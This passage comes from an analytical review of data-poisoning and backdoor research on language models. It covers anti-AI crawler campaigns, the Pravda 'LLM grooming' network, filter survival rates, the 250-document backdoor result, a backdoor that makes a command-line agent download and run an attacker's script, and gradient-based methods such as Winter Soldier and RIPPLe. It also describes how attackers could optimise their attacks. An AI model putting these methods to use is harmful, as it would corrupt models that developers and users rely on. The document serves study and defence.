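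Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison two of the datasets and found none. The closest case was a domain speculator who served advertisements in place of the pictures.

### Campaigns aimed at crawlers

Since then, several groups have tried openly to get bad text into training data. Poison Fountain, which began attracting attention in January 2026, gives website owners a stream of faulty text and code to serve to AI crawlers. Its stated aim, quoted by Futurism, is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." The poisoning is untargeted and isn't meant to plant a backdoor. Other activists run tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste its time.

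In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this material crawlers pick up. They checked 322 samples of Poison Fountain's output by hand and found at least one error in 68% of them, such as a made-up fact or code with broken logic. They also searched Common Crawl's releases from January to June 2026 for pages from eight web addresses that activists had disclosed on Reddit. Common Crawl had stored 564 different documents from three of these addresses. Of these documents, 495 came from a tarpit called Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's homemade tarpit, and only 14 from Poison Fountain.

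The developers of the tools ran all three of those sites. The other five addresses had contributed nothing, so publishing text is not enough to make a crawler collect it. One site blocked AI crawlers, one loaded its text with a script, one returned only "too many requests" errors, and one served ordinary blog posts. The fifth was the only Poison Fountain site in the sample that someone else ran, and Common Crawl had no record of it.

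The Pravda network has more resources. It consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources, and it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. So few people read these sites that many researchers think they are aimed at AI systems. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, calls the tactic "LLM grooming".

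In November 2024, Common Crawl held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site. A year later it held about 40,000. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's detailed sitemap, a list of pages for crawlers to fetch. The archive holds billions of pages, but DFRLab argues that 40,000 could matter on subjects about which little else exists. A Chinese operation called Glassbridge was much less successful at getting its text into the archive. Its sites load their articles with scripts, so the Glassbridge pages that DFRLab checked in Common Crawl contained no article text.

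### Do filters remove the poison?

The usual reply to these campaigns is that AI companies filter and review datasets long before training, as TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out. Two studies from 2026 tested how well public filters work.

Graf and colleagues studied comments that an outsider leaves on other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, they worked on saved copies from Common Crawl and replaced genuine comments with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps of Dolma 3. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

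P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

About 0.13% of all crawled pages could carry a poisoned comment into the finished corpus. Graf and colleagues note that this is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But reaching 0.13% would require a comment on every page that has a comment section, or about 68 million comments in a crawl of 2 billion pages. A more realistic attacker would aim for far fewer. In experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and Graf and colleagues estimate that getting that many into the corpus would take attempts on between 100,000 and 1 million pages.

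About 4% of the comments in the simulation survived both extraction and filtering. Most of the losses had little to do with the poison. The language filter, for instance, passed only 40.4% of the pages that reached it, and pages with their original comments passed all the filters only slightly more often than poisoned pages (7.2% compared with 5.5%). The simulation assumes, in the attacker's favor, that every comment gets past spam filters and moderators and stays up until the crawler arrives. Anyone can also buy advertisements on other people's pages, but the ad text doesn't appear in the pages that Common Crawl saves.

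Zhang and colleagues ran the activists' material through reconstructions of three public recipes for filtering web text. The table shows the share of documents that each one kept.

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages, generated from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
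| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

How much poisoned text survives filtering depends heavily on the developer's recipe. C4's recipe kept half of the Poison Fountain text, while DCLM-baseline's removed nearly all of it, along with nearly all of everything else. None of the recipes removed text because it was wrong. FineWeb's rejected most of Poison Fountain's output because it resembles technical documentation, and it rejected real documentation even more often. Two of the recipes kept a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of the raw crawl, mainly because only 28.1% of the raw crawl is in English.

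Filters for code did even less. StarCoder2's filtering recipe kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. Filtering reduced the share of faulty code only from 66.5% to 65.2%. However, StarCoder2's data comes from code repositories, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to one.

Poison designed to plant backdoors also got through the filters. Zhang and colleagues compared examples from three published attacks with their clean originals, and the survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. This is unsurprising, since the filters are designed to remove badly formed text, which a competent attacker avoids writing.

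Direct evidence from a finished corpus is scarcer. Zhang and colleagues searched a part of FineWeb containing more than 443 million documents for the 36 Nepenthes pages that the matching crawls had captured. They found one, about as many as their reconstruction predicted.

DFRLab tested a finished model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, by giving it the opening of a known article and checking whether it continued the text word for word. The model reproduced almost all of a 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab takes this as a sign that being in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee a place in Meta's training data. That is probably right, but the test is weak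 evidence for it, because models can reproduce only a small part of their training data word for word. The RT article may also have reached Meta through some other copy.

The evidence on filtering is limited to a handful of public recipes and one model from 2024. It shows that several widely used public filters can't recognise poison as such. Neither filtering study tested a commercial developer's private pipeline, which might do much better, but outsiders can't check.

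Developers could reduce the risk by using information about where text comes from. Graf and colleagues suggest handling comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive crawls to spot new additions. Stripping out all comments would be simpler, but it would also remove useful discussion. Zhang and colleagues point out that activists often announce their sites, so developers can block those by name. This would not work against an attacker who kept their sites secret.

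### What the attacker can find out

The attacker's knowledge varies even more than the filters do. If a dataset is published as a list of links, an attacker knows exactly which addresses it uses before spending any money. Common Crawl publishes an index, so anyone can look up whether it has saved a particular page. If the developer releases the finished corpus, as FineWeb's did, the attacker can search it for the poisoned text. The attacker can also test a text against published filters and rewrite it until it passes.

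Zhang and colleagues note that companies don't publish what their commercial crawlers fetch or store. An attacker could wait for the finished model and try the trigger on it, but that may take many months. If the trigger doesn't work, the attacker can't tell whether the crawler missed the text, a filter removed it, or the model was trained on it but didn't learn the backdoor. The attacker therefore has to publish much more text than should be necessary, which makes discovery more likely.

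Open developers are therefore easier to target and to audit than secretive ones. Graf, Zhang and their colleagues relied on that openness in their work.

### Training or live search?

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. Many people took this as proof that the network had poisoned the models' training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy said the network had done so, and the American Sunlight Project had already called this likely. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) made the same claim in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to "retrieved data".

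Many chatbots search the web while answering, and the operator can stop false text found this way by blocking the site. False text in the training data is much harder to remove. Text found through search also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't plant a backdoor in them.

Speed is one way to tell whether a chatbot got a false claim from its training data or from a web search. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published a joke article ranking himself as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. They almost certainly found the article by searching, because no company trains and releases a large model in a day, though Schneier presents the case as poisoned training data. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, reported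 that the search engine's AI summary announced that Donald Trump had died of rabies, a hoax by a Reddit group devoted to misleading AI. That claim probably came from a search too.

Larger studies also suggest that AI assistants find hostile-state sources through search. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The share didn't rise before the election, and the researchers attributed the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages.

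Researchers also disagree about how often chatbots repeat propaganda. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit from April 2025, found false claims in only 5% of 416 answers. It criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) also found much lower rates than earlier work had suggested. But *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), reports that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. These results are compatible because GDI deliberately asked about topics that mainstream news hardly covers.

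The few Pravda citations that the 2025 audit found are as consistent with deliberate grooming as with an accident. The audit attributes them to data voids, its term for gaps in what other sources cover, and argues that this is evidence against grooming. But a propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to write about topics that nobody else covers.

None of this rules out an effect through training. Most Pravda articles are newer than Llama 3.1's training data, so DFRLab's test couldn't detect them. Settling the question would require a similar test on a recent model with search switched off, but companies rarely release large models in the raw form needed.

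## How much poisoned text does pre-training take?

An attacker must get enough text past the crawler and the filters to change the model. Until 2025, researchers measured pre-training poison as a share of the corpus, so a bigger corpus seemed to need more poisoned text. Later experiments suggest that a simple backdoor needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, however big the corpus is. Backdoors that could do real damage seem to need far more documents, and researchers have tested them only on small models.

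### Poisoning one token in a thousand

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested for the first time whether poison from pre-training survives the later training that produces a chatbot. They pre-trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. The attacker supplied 0.1% of each model's tokens, or 100 million. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on clean conversations and trained it to prefer good answers to bad ones.

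The attacker doesn't know the developer's chat template, the markers that show the model where each speaker's turn begins. The poisoned documents therefore imitated conversations in five public templates, none of which the developer used. The team tested four attacks, each in separate models.

| Attack | Intended behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Produce gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
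| Context extraction | Repeat the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written extraction attack |
| Jailbreaking | Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | Prefer one product, or state a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

Belief manipulation has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor, and it affects every user who asks about the topic.

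The models never learned the jailbreaking backdoor, so its failure doesn't show that safety training removed it. Even before safety training, they couldn't give a coherent answer to a harmful request when the trigger was present. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suspect that learning this behaviour takes more poison or a more capable model than they used.

The gibberish attack worked about as well with 0.01% of the training data poisoned as with 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly persisted at 0.001%, which is 1 million tokens. Since every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, these results can't show whether the attack needs a million poisoned tokens or 0.001% of the corpus.

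Zhang, Rando and colleagues argued that a real attacker could poison 0.1% of the pre-training data by editing Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the data for OLMo, the open model they copied. Wikipedia's share of the newer Dolma 3 corpus is too small for that.

### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues tested whether the amount of poisoned text has to grow in proportion to the corpus. They pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research found makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data, and they ran every case three times, for a total of 72 models.

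The backdoor was again the gibberish attack, in which each poisoned document started as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after the trigger. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

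With 250 or 500 documents, the rise was above 200 at the end of training for every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The models learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

To compare this with the older assumption, take the 13-billion-parameter model and its 260 billion tokens. A poison rate of 0.1% is 260 million tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the attacker would need

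260,000,000 / 1,680 ≈ 155,000 documents.

The attack worked with 250 documents, about 620 times fewer. They contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the corpus. The table shows the same calculation for the other sizes.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% rate | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.0011% |
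| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

The access an attacker needs depends on whether the attack requires a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. If it requires a fixed share, developers become safer as their corpora grow, because few people can write hundreds of thousands of documents and get them all collected. If it requires a fixed number, such as 250 pages, one person could write them all, and a larger corpus helps the attacker because the developer collects from more places where strangers can write.

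However, all 250 documents must reach the training run, so an attacker would have to publish many more.

### Why the number could matter more than the share

In the main comparison, larger models were trained on larger datasets. Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have hidden an effect of dilution. In the extra runs with half and double the data, the amount of clean text varied fourfold while the model size stayed the same, and the attack worked about equally well in all of them. Souly and colleagues still do not rule out a small dilution effect that larger models overcome.

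The researchers also tested Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints, or copies saved during training. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed training from the halfway checkpoint with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. At any point in training, the attack success rate (ASR) depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on how much clean text had come between them.

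The number of poisoned examples needed did depend on how they were spread across batches. A model processes its training data in batches and updates its weights after each one. When the researchers packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the attack needed more of them, perhaps because fewer updates included poison. In one test, four batches made up entirely of poison gave a high ASR whether the model had already seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so this took about 4,000 poisoned examples. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number barely changes with the amount of clean data, not that 250 examples are enough for every backdoor or every way of mixing the data.

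Clean text has so little effect probably because it never contains a rare trigger. Billions of ordinary sentences teach the model nothing about what should follow the trigger, so they don't directly contradict the poison.

Poison that is meant to make a model worse in general works differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random poison raises a model's perplexity on clean text compared with an unpoisoned model. They found that the damage roughly follows a power law in the poison rate ε:

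P_poisoned / P_clean − 1 ≈ C · ε^a.

A small share of poison should shift the weights by an amount proportional to ε. If the clean model is at a smooth minimum of the loss, a small shift raises the loss in proportion to the shift squared. This predicts a = 2, so halving the share of poison should cut the damage to a quarter. In the experiments, a wasn't a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues show that rare, extreme examples in the data could explain this. They didn't test backdoors. Random poison affects the same predictions that clean text trains, so it makes sense to measure it as a share of the data. That reason is weaker for a backdoor with a rare trigger, because little clean text trains the predictions that the trigger affects.

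### What happens when clean training continues

Further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. After the German backdoor reached an ASR of nearly 100%, Souly and colleagues trained the model on clean data for at least another 1,700 steps, and the ASR slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the earlier batches. They tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

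In another test, they planted the backdoor near the end of Pythia's training, using five fully poisoned batches, and then finished the original training run. The attack success rate fell roughly logarithmically, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the backdoor still partly worked at the end.

Clean training also helped the attacker in one way. Just after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German, but this nearly stopped as clean training continued. The backdoor became weaker but more precise, so ordinary users would be less likely to discover it by accident.

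Training aimed at the behaviour was much more effective. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not they had first used 52,000 other examples to teach the model to follow instructions. In both this experiment and their similar one with GPT-3.5-turbo, they already knew which behaviour to train against.

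None of the 72 main models went through post-training, and Souly and colleagues say they haven't shown a successful attack from start to finish.

### Why gibberish leaves harmful behaviour open

Backdoors that make a model produce gibberish are practical to study because researchers can measure their effect at any point in pre-training. The effect of a jailbreaking backdoor can be seen only after safety training has taught the model to refuse, because before then the model will continue a harmful text whether or not it contains a trigger.

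But gibberish is also an easy target, because almost any broken output counts as a success and the model doesn't need to understand the request. Zhang, Rando and colleagues got reliable gibberish but no working jailbreak at the same 0.1% poisoning rate, which suggests that the amount of poison needed depends heavily on the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* similarly argues that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that so few documents could teach a leading model to carry out a complicated data theft.

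A gibberish backdoor would be useless to the film distributor in the earlier example, because a model that broke down whenever a film's title appeared would only lead the review company to investigate. Gibberish suits an attacker who wants a system to fail, such as a publisher who puts the trigger on its web pages to stop chatbots from using them.

### A backdoor that runs commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent that works through a computer's command line download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so the same backdoor could steal files one day and delete them the next.

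The team pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open models. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, training it first on about 144,000 examples of tool use, general tasks and safe answers, then on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The attacker can only add text to the corpus and doesn't know the model's architecture or chat template.

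They compared two kinds of poison. Demonstrations are invented conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command. Declarations are ordinary-looking documents that state as a fact that the trigger calls for that command. They also compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to put in front of the agent, for example on a web page. The other was ordinary text, any file path containing a certain company's name. People working on that company's computers would type such paths themselves, so the attacker wouldn't have to deliver the trigger.

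Hu and colleagues ran each of about 1,000 test prompts 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once. The table shows the results for declarations at the end of post-training, averaged over three training runs, along with the rate for a single attempt.

| Model size | Ordinary text, at least one hit in 32 | Ordinary text, single attempt | Rare string, at least one hit in 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
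|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The most quoted figure, 92.7%, is the share of prompts on which the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries. A user who makes such a request once faces a risk of about 51%, which is still very serious. For the rare string, the single-try risk is below 2%.

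Hu and colleagues count 32 attempts because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But each set of 32 attempts repeated the same prompt, and the successes were concentrated on certain prompts. If every prompt with the rare string had a 1.8% chance per attempt, 32 attempts would produce at least one hit about 44% of the time (1 − 0.982³² ≈ 0.44). The measured figure was 10.5%, so most prompts had almost no chance of triggering the command and a few had a much higher one. An attacker who can put the string in many different tasks should therefore do better than one who keeps retrying a single task.

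Results also varied a lot between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger, they ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs. The largest model's results were more consistent, ranging from 87.9% to 96.7%.

With the ordinary-text trigger, the backdoor's average success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 30.2% right after pre-training to 92.0% after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning taught the model the chat format in which it could act on what it had learned. Preference training and reinforcement learning then made little difference. Poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on general tests (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size), and without a trigger they never produced the command on a standard set of 300 command-line tasks.

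Demonstrations hardly worked, reaching 3.2% with ordinary text and 0.0% with the rare string at 4 billion parameters, counting 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a habit, which clean conversations can overwrite, while a declaration teaches it a false claim as fact. Ordinary post-training does not correct that claim. Declarations are also harder to filter out, because they are ordinary prose rather than mock conversations.

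Some of the large gap between the two triggers may come from how well the attacker's command fitted the test prompts. The prompts with the ordinary-text trigger were requests to set something up on a computer, and some already asked for a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script was a natural response. The prompts with the rare string were unrelated tasks, such as checking when files last changed, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. Clean models never produced the attacker's command on either set, so the poison did cause the behaviour. But the ordinary-text tests lacked a close control, such as the same setup requests with another company's name in the path, so it is unclear how often similar text would activate the backdoor.

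### Do the two studies agree?

Hu and colleagues used far more poison than Souly and colleagues. They poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, which is 100 million tokens, or 238 times the 420,000 tokens in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. The difference in the number of documents is even larger, because Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 short documents of around 200 tokens each.

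They also tried lower poisoning rates with the rare string at 4 billion parameters. At 0.01%, or 50,000 documents, the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 0.8% of prompts. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it did so on 1.4%. The success rates for a single attempt were 0.04% and 0.07%. Hu and colleagues correctly conclude that the backdoor persists even at the lowest poisoning rate, since the success rate on the same tasks without the trigger was 0%. But the effect is small, as 1.4% is only about 14 prompts out of 1,000.

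At that lowest rate, the poison came to about 500,000 tokens and produced a barely detectable backdoor. Souly and colleagues needed slightly less poisoned text to reliably trigger gibberish in every model up to 13 billion parameters. The studies differ in the backdoor's behaviour, the kind of document and whether the model went through post-training, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

The main experiments by Hu and colleagues can't show whether the number or the share matters, because every model trained on a corpus of the same size. In an appendix, they report extra runs in which the corpus grew with the model. For the rare string, three of their runs used 50,000 documents:

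| Model size | Corpus | Poison rate | At least one hit in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

These results differ between model sizes but neither rise nor fall steadily. They should be similar or rise with model size if only the number of poisoned documents mattered, and fall steadily if only their share of the training data did. But each figure comes from a single training run, and runs varied so much in the main experiment that chance could explain the pattern.

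In the extra runs with 250 documents, the success rate was 0% in all five cases, so nobody has planted a command-running backdoor with 250 documents. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, because the documents were so short that they contained only about 50,000 tokens in total, an eighth of what the gibberish attack used.

There is also reason to doubt that a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough for an ordinary-text trigger. Chen and colleagues found, in fine-tuning experiments with verb-tense triggers, that clean text containing the trigger weakens a backdoor. As a corpus grows, more of its clean documents mention a given company's name, while a rare string remains absent from them. Hu and colleagues tested the ordinary-text trigger with 250 and 2,500 poisoned documents, and it failed both times, so its behaviour between 2,500 documents and 0.1% of the training data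 is unknown.

### Teaching a response that never appears in the data

In all these attacks, a developer who knew what to look for could search the corpus and find the trigger next to the bad behaviour. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) removed that evidence. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained a model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, and the model learns to link them although neither appears in the data.

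To find text that will teach this link, the owner computes the gradient that the secret pair would produce, then searches for other text whose gradient points in nearly the same direction. In symbols, the search looks for a text x that maximises

cos(∇L(secret), ∇L(x)),

where L is the training loss and the cosine is 1 when two directions match exactly. Training on x then pushes the weights roughly where training on the secret would have pushed them.

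Bouaziz and colleagues pre-trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens. Less than 0.005% of the tokens, at most 500,000, were poisoned to teach the models secret responses to secret prompts. The poison didn't noticeably change general test scores. The researchers then gave the largest model the secret prompts and checked whether the secret responses were among its 20 most likely next tokens. The chance that an unpoisoned model would have done as well was below 10⁻⁵⁵.

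That number is strong evidence that the model was trained on the poisoned text, but it is not an attack success rate, because a token can be among the 20 most likely and still rarely appear in an answer. The secrets were also random tokens, and the researchers left the question of whether they survive post-training to future work.

The method requires more of an attacker than the other attacks do, because the attacker has to know the victim's tokenizer and architecture and train a similar model to compute the gradients. Poison made with one model size worked on the others, but Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test other tokenizers. The poisoned passages look like gibberish, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. They also appeared in the data repeatedly, so deduplication would probably remove many of the copies. For now, a developer who can't find the behaviour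 by searching can still catch the poison with ordinary filters.

### Larger models and longer training

The largest model in any of these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest that ran commands had 4 billion. Leading developers train much larger models on trillions of tokens. Many of these larger models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. None of the studies poisoned a mixture-of-experts model.

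The spacing between poisoned documents could matter in larger training runs. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on a poisoned document about once every billion tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be 40 billion tokens apart. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor fades during clean training, but they couldn't test whether, at that spacing, the effect of one poisoned document would fade before the model reached the next.

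Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size for declarations with both triggers, and they expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable. Zhang, Rando and colleagues saw a clear increase only for context extraction. Graf and colleagues used poisoned comments to make models favour one product or organisation over another, and found the opposite after post-training. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias after fine-tuning, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. That attack had no trigger, so fine-tuning may affect it differently from attacks that use one.

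Many developers now end pre-training with a stage that concentrates on high-quality text, but Hu and colleagues left this stage out. That stage would give the backdoor time to fade, unless the high-quality text was poisoned too. They also gave their agents single-step tasks, while developers train commercial agents on tasks with many steps.

For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend defences that work whether or not the model has been poisoned. A developer can run the agent in a sandbox with few permissions, allow only approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These measures apply to the agent's actions, so they don't depend on recognising the trigger.

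Only the companies that train the largest models can measure how much poisoned text it takes to backdoor those models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that these companies plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs at several poisoning rates, then check which backdoors still work in the finished model.

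## Does a backdoor in downloaded weights survive the victim's fine-tuning?

An attacker who publishes a model doesn't need access to the victim's machine or data, because the victim installs the weights voluntarily. In the earlier example, the film distributor uploads an altered BERT and the review company downloads it.

In return, the attacker loses control of the weights. The company fine-tunes BERT on its own reviews before using it, which usually changes every weight, including those that produce the backdoor. Neural networks also tend to lose some of what they learned before when they learn a new task, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A victim who installs a finished classifier without training it further gets the backdoor intact.

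Clean fine-tuning data, like clean pre-training data, hardly ever contains a rare trigger, so fine-tuning weakens the backdoor only when it happens to change the weights the backdoor depends on. Attackers therefore try to store the backdoor in weights that the victim's training will barely change, or to choose weights that this training won't push in a direction that weakens the backdoor.

### Planning for the victim's training

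Kurita and colleagues tested both ideas on BERT with two kinds of attacker. One has the exact dataset the victim will train on, while the other has only proxy data, such as IMDB reviews when the victim will train on the shorter film-review sentences of SST-2. Neither attacker knows the victim's learning rate or other training settings.

Let FT(θ) be the weights that the victim ends up with after fine-tuning θ. The attacker's loss L_P is low when the model gives triggered texts the target label. The attacker wants to publish the weights

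θ_P = arg min_θ L_P(FT(θ)).

The attacker's optimisation problem includes the victim's training, as in the concealed poisoning attack by Wallace and colleagues, so solving it exactly again takes too much computation. In the simplest shortcut, plain poisoning, the attacker ignores the fine-tuning, trains the model on a mixture of clean and triggered texts, and hopes that the backdoor lasts.

RIPPLe, short for Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning, takes the victim's first training step into account. If the victim's loss is L_FT and the learning rate is η, that step moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L_FT(θ). The attacker's loss then changes by approximately

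−η ∇L_P(θ)ᵀ∇L_FT(θ).

The victim's step strengthens the backdoor by lowering the attacker's loss when the inner product of the two gradients is positive, and weakens it when the product is negative. Suppose a model has only two weights, the attacker's gradient ∇L_P is (1, 2), and the learning rate η is 0.1. If the victim's gradient ∇L_FT is (1, −1), the inner product is 1 − 2 = −1, and the step raises the attacker's loss by about 0.1. If ∇L_FT is (1, 1), the inner product is 3, and the step lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.3.

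RIPPLe adds a penalty for negative products, so the attacker minimises

L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ)ᵀ∇L_FT(θ)),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight example, the penalty is λ in the first case and zero in the second. An attacker without the victim's data computes ∇L_FT on proxy data instead. The approximation is good only for small steps close to the published weights, and the victim takes many steps, so RIPPLe can't guarantee anything about the finished model.

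*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) applies a similar idea to larger models by optimising the trigger so that the two gradients point in similar directions. According to its analysis, the backdoor should then survive as long as fine-tuning doesn't increase the clean-task loss.

### Embedding surgery

Fine-tuning barely changes a rare token's embedding, the vector that BERT stores for it, because the victim's data gives that vector almost no gradient. Kurita and colleagues use this to link the trigger to the target label before they run RIPPLe. They find ten words that are strongly associated with the label, such as "great" and "amazing" for positive reviews, and average the embeddings of these words from a model fine-tuned on clean data. They then replace the trigger's embedding with this average.

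To choose the ten words, the attacker trains a simple word-counting classifier and looks for words with a large weight. The attacker also favours frequent words, because a rare word may signal praise in one dataset and mean nothing in another. Favouring frequent words matters most when the attacker has proxy data.

### Results on sentiment, toxicity and spam

In the main experiments, Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned each poisoned BERT on clean data and then inserted triggers into texts that the model should have classified as negative, toxic or spam. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning. A range means they tried several proxy datasets.

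| Task | Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLe with embedding surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Exact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment | Proxy | 14.5–100% | 99.8–100% | 100% |
| Toxicity | Exact | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity | Proxy | 74.2–79.5% | 80.4–87.1% | 96.7–100% |
| Spam | Exact | 97.1% | 0.4% | 57.8% |
| Spam | Proxy | 97.3% | 24.5% | 60.5% |

An unpoisoned BERT misclassified 4.2% of the triggered texts in the sentiment test, 7.3% in the toxicity test and 0.4% in the spam test. For sentiment and toxicity, the attacker therefore hardly needed the victim's data. The poisoned sentiment models also remained accurate on clean text, scoring between 92.2% and 92.4% with RIPPLe and embedding surgery, compared with 92.9% for the unpoisoned model.

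Only one spam attack was both stealthy and fairly successful. With the exact data, RIPPLe and embedding surgery had a 57.8% success rate and left the filter's score on ordinary email (macro F1, an average over the two classes) at 98.8. Plain poisoning succeeded 97% of the time but cut that score from 99.0 to 41.0. With proxy data, even the best method left the score at 68.8, and a company that tested such a filter would reject it. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam is harder to disguise because it is full of obvious signals, such as repeated offers of quick money. The emails were also long, averaging about 328 words, and each needed 30 inserted trigger words, compared with one in a film-review sentence.

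These results depend heavily on how the victim trains. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 cut the sentiment ASR from 100% to 65%, even though the attacker had the exact data. When the researchers also reduced the batch size from 32 to 8, embedding surgery mattered more:

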